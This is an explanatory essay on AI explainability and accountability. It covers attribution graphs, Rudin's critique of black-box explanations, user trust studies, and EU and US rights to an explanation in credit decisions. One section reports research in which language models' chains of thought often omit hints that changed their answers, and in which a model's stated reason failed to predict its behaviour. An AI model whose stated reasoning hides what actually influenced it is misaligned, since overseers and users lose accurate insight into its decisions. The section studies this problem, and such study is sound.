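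Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that hold for every prompt. Many of the strongest link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Weighting the connections by how often their features are active at the same time removed many of these, but it can hide a feature that matters because it always switches another off. They had most success with two-digit addition, where they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and could interpret most of the remaining connections.

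VPD's explanations also haven't yet been shown to combine into an explanation of a whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much an attack on supposedly unneeded components could change the model's predictions. The KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions don't change, reached 0.83 with a 20-step attack and 40.2 with a 320-step attack. Some combinations of these components therefore change the output drastically, and it isn't known whether combining many explanations would produce any of them.

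The largest uncertainty is whether these methods scale. Bushnaq and colleagues split up a model with about 67 million weights, and they describe scaling to larger models as work still to be done. Attribution graphs have reached larger models, including Haiku and, in an appendix by Arora and colleagues, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3. But those results concern selected tasks, and a method that can explain how a large model gets from Dallas to Austin may not be able to explain why it gave a particular piece of medical or financial advice. An answer several paragraphs long consists of hundreds of predicted tokens, each with its own graph, and every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

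## What one explanation can do for trust

People who ask a chatbot for medical or financial advice want to know whether to rely on the answer. How much an explanation helps depends on whether they want to trust that one answer, the model's outputs on similar inputs, or the model in general.

Suppose the bank tells Applicant A that it refused her because she has neither a clean payment record nor long employment. To judge whether the refusal was right, she needs a faithful explanation, because a reason an employee picked from her file afterwards is no evidence of what the model did. She also needs to know whether both claims about her are true and whether they are good reasons to refuse a loan. A faithful explanation may well convince her that the decision was bad.

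Her cousin, whose application is nearly the same, might expect the same treatment. For that inference to hold, the explanation must also be locally stable, meaning that it hardly changes between the two applications.

To trust the model in general, an auditor needs to check cases that represent everyone it will be used on. If she checks faithful explanations of 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no bad reasons, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's decisions rest on bad reasons, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One good explanation only lets her conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 95%, and only if the decision was chosen at random rather than by the bank.

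Justifying distrust of a model takes much less evidence than justifying trust. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have stopped giving them that treatment. Testing the model on old records wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the pattern in those records was real. But a doctor who saw a faithful explanation of one patient's score, with asthma listed as lowering the risk, could have spotted it immediately.

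### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on explanations of models that nobody understands. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, people could use it instead, so if they need the original, the explanation must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and someone who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it in their own.

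Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and give the wrong reasons for them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has studied. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could therefore match most of a model's predictions even if the model never receives anyone's race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. She would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary like this may still matter for fairness, as with redlining, but it doesn't give the reason for an individual prisoner's score.

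Her first argument works well against a simple model that is supposed to imitate the original everywhere, but less well against local explanations, which can be exactly right because they cover so little. "A clean record would have got you approved" is true because it comes from running the bank's own model, even though it couldn't replace that model. A proven sufficient reason is also exact.

An explanation can be true and still leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of a method that highlights the parts of a photograph a network used to classify it. For a photograph of a dog, the method highlights nearly the same areas as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The highlights may correctly show which parts the network used, but they don't explain why it classified the photograph as a husky rather than a flute.

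Rudin instead proposes using models that people can understand as a whole. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS found three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, that Rudin says are as accurate as COMPAS. Staff using these rules also have fewer entries to get wrong. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

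A judge can also see what a simple model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They couldn't learn it from a list of the main factors in one defendant's score, because the list would omit both factors that made little difference to that score and factors the model never uses.

CORELS is also a partial counterexample to Robbins's objection that a bank able to name the acceptable factors wouldn't need machine learning. Its three rules look like something a person might have written, but it learned them from data.

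### When there is no simple model

Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be hard to understand, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. She worked on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

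Fleisher agrees that simple models are better where they are about as accurate as complex ones, but he notes that many developers think deep neural networks perform much better at tasks such as image recognition and translation. Chatbots are an even clearer case, since nobody has a short list of rules that can answer medical questions in ordinary English. Rudin's advice is therefore much easier to follow for credit scoring than for language models.

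People can also have good reason to trust a model they can't explain. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. He compares this to using a microscope. Scientists trust what they see partly because the microscope's makers applied the laws of optics, and partly because trained observers can recognise a good image and other scientists can reject a bad one. For an algorithm, the equivalent evidence includes technical tests, sound research practice and expert scrutiny. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that, on this view, people can establish a model's reliability without understanding its inner workings.

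Durán doesn't think high accuracy alone is enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure (AUC), meaning it would rank a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán still denies that they could justifiably judge from someone's face that the person was a criminal. Developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and he doubts that the result would survive a larger and more diverse set of photographs.

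He also says that transparency doesn't help here, because it would only reveal which facial features the network used. This seems too pessimistic. Most people who learned that the network had called a man a criminal because of the curve of his mouth would rightly trust it less. In a footnote, Durán allows that a defender of explainable AI could make a similar reply.

A model's overall reliability is also a weak guide to whether one particular output is right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. It could be right about everyone in a group that makes up 90% of applicants and right only half the time about the rest, so an applicant from the smaller group would have little reason to trust it. Testing the two groups separately would reveal the difference, but somebody has to think of doing that. Explanations of a few strange outputs can suggest which groups to test.

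### How explanations affect people's judgement

An explanation can make people trust a model more without helping them decide when it is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of doctors and other users, only eight of which (15.7%) it rates as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and an image showing which areas had influenced it:

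| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scan | 82.5% |
| The scan and the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, the prediction and the explanation | 88.5% |

The prediction significantly improved the surgeons' accuracy, but adding the explanation raised it by only another 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, that is about seven more correct readings out of 875. This explanation showed only which parts of the scan the network had used, and Rudin criticises explanations of that kind for leaving out too much, so the result doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

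People's opinions of explanations tend to be more favourable. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated a method that highlights parts of an image highly for understandability and trust. A third study randomly assigned 118 people, who were not medical experts, to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another scoring method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ratings like these can't show whether explanations improve diagnoses.

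Even a measured gain in accuracy can be misleading. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the researchers included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would also have improved accuracy in those cases. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to include wrong advice and check whether people reject it.

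People may also trust a system instead of checking it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who used an AI system to check facts and could see both its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are small, and they don't show that the explanations caused the trust. But they suggest that people who are more willing to use an explanation may be less likely to find out that it is wrong.

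How a system presents its explanations seems to matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that plausible but incorrect explanations can manipulate people's trust. It also describes two encouraging results. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people engage with an explanation before they decided, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped when they revealed where the AI might fail.

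### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought). Anyone can follow this reasoning without access to the weights. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, so it may sound plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

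In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by comparing a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the model switched to option A when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, 39% of the time.

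Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. He found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had apparently changed the answer, and another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best and had almost no relation to the models' size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
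|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were least likely to mention hints that resembled ordinary social pressure, which are probably the hints users most often give unintentionally.

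Many users see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, searching both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed about two-thirds of the influences, even if any mention of the hint counts as disclosing its influence.

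The exact percentages are uncertain. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, almost twice the original figure, and thinks his more explicit hints were one reason. The rate also depends on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, his main judge gave 68.3%, while a combination of keyword matching and three other judges gave 98.9%.

A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, extended the test to 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had said that its recent models rarely used such hints, which would make the test uninformative, but the post found that all 30 models still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely said so. However, OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic provide only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned the hint. The post also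 failed to reproduce the published results for DeepSeek-R1. When two Claude models judged the same transcripts, the older one found much less acknowledgement of the hints than the newer one, and nobody knows which was right.

All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than an incorrect one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap could arise because a model that gets a question wrong may get it right on a second try without using the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help reduced the gap to 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

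If a model's explanation mentions a hint, that is fairly good evidence that the model used it, but leaving the hint out is poor evidence that it didn't. A user who suspects that her opinion influenced a chatbot's answer would do better to delete the opinion from her prompt and ask again than to rely on the chatbot's explanation.

### Predicting the next answer

A stated reason can leave things out and still help someone predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of them about tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Another language model saw the first question and answer and predicted the answer to the second, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. They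 measured the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the NSG (normalised simulatability gain) would be 9/30, or 30%. The actual values ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models treat similar inputs, but most of the errors remained. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some knowledge of its own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

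Under one definition, an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict related outputs. Rudin's example of race and rearrest shows that this isn't quite enough, because an explanation could predict a model's outputs well by naming a feature the model never uses. Passing this test is therefore better evidence for trusting the model's outputs on similar inputs than for trusting the stated reason.

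Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models that read them predicted the second answer incorrectly. On the income questions, a misleading explanation was about 1.4 times as likely when the second question changed the person's education, while changing sex or race made almost no difference. Hiding social bias therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misleading explanations.

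In one of the exceptions, Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men. The first explanation was clear and reasonable, but someone who read only that explanation would have expected the car to go straight both times.

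## What accountability requires beyond one explanation

An applicant who distrusts a bank's explanation may need the bank to answer for its decision, and perhaps to reverse it. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) define accountability as the ability to make someone answerable for their actions. They treat explanations as only one contribution to it, alongside records that let people trace a decision and audits that evaluate how a system works. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a refused phone contract, shows that an explanation may achieve little if nobody can check it.

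### A contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK sought her explanation from the credit agency, not the operator. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In an earlier case, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score.

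Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency challenged the order in court. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that what the agency had told her didn't allow her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

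The loan model shows why "equal weighting" is a poor explanation. If the bank gives this explanation to Applicant A, who has adequate income but neither a clean payment record nor long employment, she still won't know how many points she needed or whether each fact counted for or against her. She also might not notice if the explanation were false. A model that gave one point for each fact and approved applicants with at least two points would refuse her, as the real model does. The two models would give different decisions for only one of the eight kinds of applicant, those with a clean record and long employment but inadequate income.

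The Vienna court had reason to think that the agency had given CK wrong information. The details she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had classified her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court feared that if people could not check such information, any company could satisfy the law by providing false information.

It therefore appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's minimum list had four items, and the loan model has an equivalent for each:

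| What the expert said CK should receive | The equivalent for Applicant A |
|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor | Her salary, payment record and employment dates |
| The formula that produced the score | 2 × income + payment record + employment |
| The value she received for each factor | 2, 0 and 0 |
| The ranges within which different data get the same value | For example, every salary of £25,000 or more counts as adequate |

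With this list, Applicant A could recalculate her score of two points. She still wouldn't know that she needed three, because the list doesn't include the cut-off. That omission makes sense for a credit agency, since the phone company decides which scores to accept, but it means explaining the score might not fully explain the refusal.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the information, so the agency would have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled, writes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the list would have to cover at least 25 comparable cases and identify the people in them.

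Comparison cases can expose a false explanation that looks fine on its own. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, 25 randomly chosen loan decisions would have a 96% chance of including one that contradicted the "equal weighting" explanation. If only one applicant in a hundred was of the kind whose decision contradicted it, the chance would fall to 22%. It could be even lower if the company chose the cases, or if "comparable" cases included only applicants similar to the person asking.

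### The Court's answer

The Court ruled in February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so merely handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is describing every step in detail. The agency can't avoid its duty by pointing out that the calculation is complicated.

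This is strong legal support for the claim that the person who receives the explanation doesn't need complete knowledge of the model. A company that sent her all the model's weights and nothing else would not meet its duty. But the words "actually applied" set a stricter requirement for the company, which must report what it did and can't substitute a reason that merely sounds plausible.

Formulas can still be useful after the ruling. The loan model's formula is short enough to put in a letter and would help many applicants. De la Tour says a company may volunteer technical details as long as it also explains them in a way the person can understand.

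The Court also suggested that it might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left that decision to the Vienna court. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can often produce by running its model again with different data. However, a counterfactual may not always be enough to explain the principles applied. If CK learned that a different address would have raised her score, she still wouldn't know whether the agency had used the average income in her street or her neighbours' unpaid bills. She might want to know that before arguing that the agency had treated her unfairly.

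The Court distinguished between two problems that could lie behind the contradiction in CK's case. If the agency never gave her the profile it had prepared for the phone operator, she can demand that profile under her general right to see her own data. If that profile's result differed from the result the agency told her about, the agency must explain the difference. An explanation could therefore accurately describe the wrong calculation. For example, "equal weighting" might have correctly described one score while the operator relied on another.

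### What CK may see and what a court may see

De la Tour had proposed a stronger right. He thought the information should be complete enough for CK to verify it, including whether there was a consistent causal link between the agency's method and its result. The explanation has to be true, but the Court's answer doesn't require that CK be able to verify this herself.

De la Tour's proposal would have been difficult to apply anyway, because he also said that the agency need not disclose its algorithm, only describe its method, its criteria and their weighting. CK could use that description to spot an obvious contradiction, but often could not reproduce her score from it. He accepted that she might need more information to verify the explanation, and that providing it could infringe other people's rights.

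The Court held that if the agency believes the information it owes CK contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court also held that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

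The law thus treats the person who receives an explanation differently from the body that checks it. CK gets a short account in plain language, while an authority or court can receive material that would be too secret, and probably too technical, for her. This fits the technical results, since checking an explanation often takes much more information than understanding it.

But this procedure isn't an audit. A company hands over material that it objects to giving the applicant, and the authority or court examines it to decide what she may see. If the company doesn't owe her the formula in the first place, as De la Tour argued, the formula may not reach a court through this procedure. Authorities also have a separate power under the GDPR to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff must keep it confidential. An authority could therefore compare CK's score with 25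 others without showing her anybody else's file, though the judgment doesn't guarantee that it will have the time or expertise to do so.

The case also shows that enforcing a right to an explanation can be slow. The Court ruled more than five years after the final Austrian decision in CK's favour, and it still left the Vienna court to decide exactly what the agency must tell her.

### Other laws that require reasons

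The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Two other laws cover cases like Applicant A's in different ways:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | EU AI Act, Article 86 | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company that makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The organisation that uses the AI system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes them | Credit refusals, with or without AI |
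| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific reasons for the refusal |
| Position in October 2026 | In force | Formally applies, but may have no practical effect yet | In force, but the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on complex algorithms |

The GDPR's position could change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the regulation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that they were still going through the legislative process.

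Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision. If a bank employee reads a model's score and then refuses a loan, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions but within Article 86. According to Agent Liability EU's online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must answer the applicant. The developer only has to provide instructions with the information this organisation needs.

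It is unclear when applicants can rely on Article 86. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, shows that the rules for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, lists credit scoring among these systems.

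The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, and the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. Read literally, the Act already provides the right to an explanation. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The developer's duty to provide instructions is also postponed. Applicant A could try to use Article 86 now, but a bank would have a good argument that she must wait.

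She might have to wait much longer if the bank keeps its old model. The amended Act covers a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private bank's model has no such deadline. A bank that started using a model in 2026 and never significantly changed it could apparently avoid Article 86 for as long as it used that model.

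In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied this requirement to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't choose a reason from a sample form if it isn't the real one.

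The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but this did not repeal the Act. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning the content or conclusions of any of them. The bureau said it would consider reinstating some. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports the bureau's view that guidance is generally not binding and doesn't create substantive rights.

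In the EU, a binding judgment establishes that a company must explain a calculation even when it is complicated. US lenders no longer have a circular stating this, so their obligation is less clear, although an applicant could still argue that the Act itself leads to the same conclusion.

### When true reasons are not enough

All three laws give rights to individuals, but some faults are visible only across many decisions. Suppose a lender's model refuses 40% of women and 30% of men because it penalises gaps in employment, which act as a proxy for sex. Each woman refused for this reason could receive a letter that truthfully cites her employment gap, but no single letter would show that the model refuses women more often than men.

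An auditor would need to compare the refusal rates of about 360 randomly chosen applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test. Even if the lender had a good reason to consider employment gaps, it would still have to justify the difference, which no single applicant could have discovered from her own letter.

The comparison also requires data that lenders may not hold. European law restricts the use of sensitive information such as race, even to check whether a model discriminates. An exception lets developers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation extends this exception to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

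Even when nothing is wrong with the overall pattern, the company usually chooses which true reason to give. Applicant B has none of the three facts in her favour. The bank could truthfully tell her either that her inadequate income was enough for a refusal or that her unclean record and short employment together were. Suppose the bank is mistaken and her payment record is clean. If it mentions only her income, she has no reason to check her record. She might find better-paid work, apply again and be refused because of an error she could have corrected months earlier.

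Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made a related argument in 2020 about counterfactual explanations and the main reasons that US lenders give for refusals. Both mention only some features, so whoever selects them has considerable power over what the applicant learns. The danger is greatest when the company and the applicant want different things. In a dispute, for example, the applicant often wants to find weaknesses in the decision that the company would rather not reveal.

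According to Günther and colleagues, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explanations calculated for an existing model don't serve their purpose in many legal contexts. A company can choose among methods that disagree, and it can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

Based on their results, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single outputs could be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act unless companies also provide more information, such as a guarantee that the explanation holds for similar inputs. That seems too strict for a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the model, since it can correctly identify a main element of one decision. The Court's suggestion about varying CK's data supports this view, although it concerned the GDPR.

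### What a checker needs

Beaudouin and colleagues use a partly self-driving car to show how much the right amount of detail can vary. If the car doesn't recognise a cyclist, the driver needs to know only that, and that she must take over. A detailed record of how the car's systems made their decisions could overwhelm her. An investigator needs that record after a crash, because it would be nearly impossible to find the fault from the driver's warning alone.

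They think a high-stakes lawsuit or accident investigation would justify, and probably require, disclosing a system's source code and the data used to train and test it. They say source code adds little in many other situations. A neural network's code may describe only how to train and run the model, while the weights determine what it does.

Different kinds of access let a checker answer different questions about the bank:

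| What the checker has | What she can find out | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's letter and file | Whether the bank has the applicant's facts right | Whether the model used the reasons in the letter |
| Records of many applications and decisions | Whether refusal rates differ between groups | What the model would have done with an altered application |
| Permission to run the model | Whether a stated change would have reversed the refusal, and whether other changes would have too | Usually, whether a reason holds for every possible application |
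| The weights | Whether a reason is guaranteed, for models simple enough to verify, and which internal parts affected an output | Whether these are the weights the bank used at the time |
| Training data, test results and internal documents | Where a fault may have come from, and what the bank knew about it | Whether the documents are complete |

An auditor needs the version of the model that made the decision. Suppose the bank refuses Applicant A in December because she has two points and the cut-off is three. In January it lowers the cut-off to two. If the auditor reruns the application in February, the model approves it, and there seems to be no refusal to explain. The auditor can repeat the December decision only if the bank kept the application as the model received it, the weights, the cut-off and any processing steps before or after the model. The bank should also have kept the letter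 it sent and a note of any employee who overruled the model.

For this reason, logging has to begin before anyone complains. Beaudouin and colleagues describe logging as recording a program's actions immediately before or after they happen. With each decision, a bank could also store a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did. An auditor could then confirm that the model she receives is the one that refused the applicant. The fingerprint would be most useful if an outside body held it, because the bank could otherwise replace both the weights and the fingerprint.

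An auditor with access to the weights can run the model on her own computer. She then doesn't have to trust the bank's system to return the model's real outputs, and the bank can't see which applications she is testing. She can also use verifiers and methods that trace an output through the network, although neither can yet fully explain a model with billions of weights.

Even a complete account would not show who was responsible. The weights don't record who chose the training data, who decided a cut-off was acceptable, or whether a manager ignored a test that revealed a problem. Answering those questions requires documents and witnesses. In CK's case, the credit agency calculated the score, the phone operator acted on it, and a public authority accepted the agency's inadequate answer. Each could be at fault for something different, and an explanation of the score would cover only the agency's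 part.

Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, can request these documents and other information held under the Act when they need them for their work. They ask the authority that supervises AI systems on the market, which must obtain the material from the developer or user if necessary. They can do this even if an applicant doesn't know what to ask for. However, the postponed duties include keeping technical documentation, so these bodies may have less to request about credit models until December 2027.

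Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost in providing explanations, and they count the cost of creating and storing logs. They argue that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. By that standard, a full expert investigation of CK's refusal might look excessive, since it would probably cost more than her phone contract. But a credit agency applies the same rule to many people, and one audit of that rule could protect all of them, including those who never ask why a company refused them.
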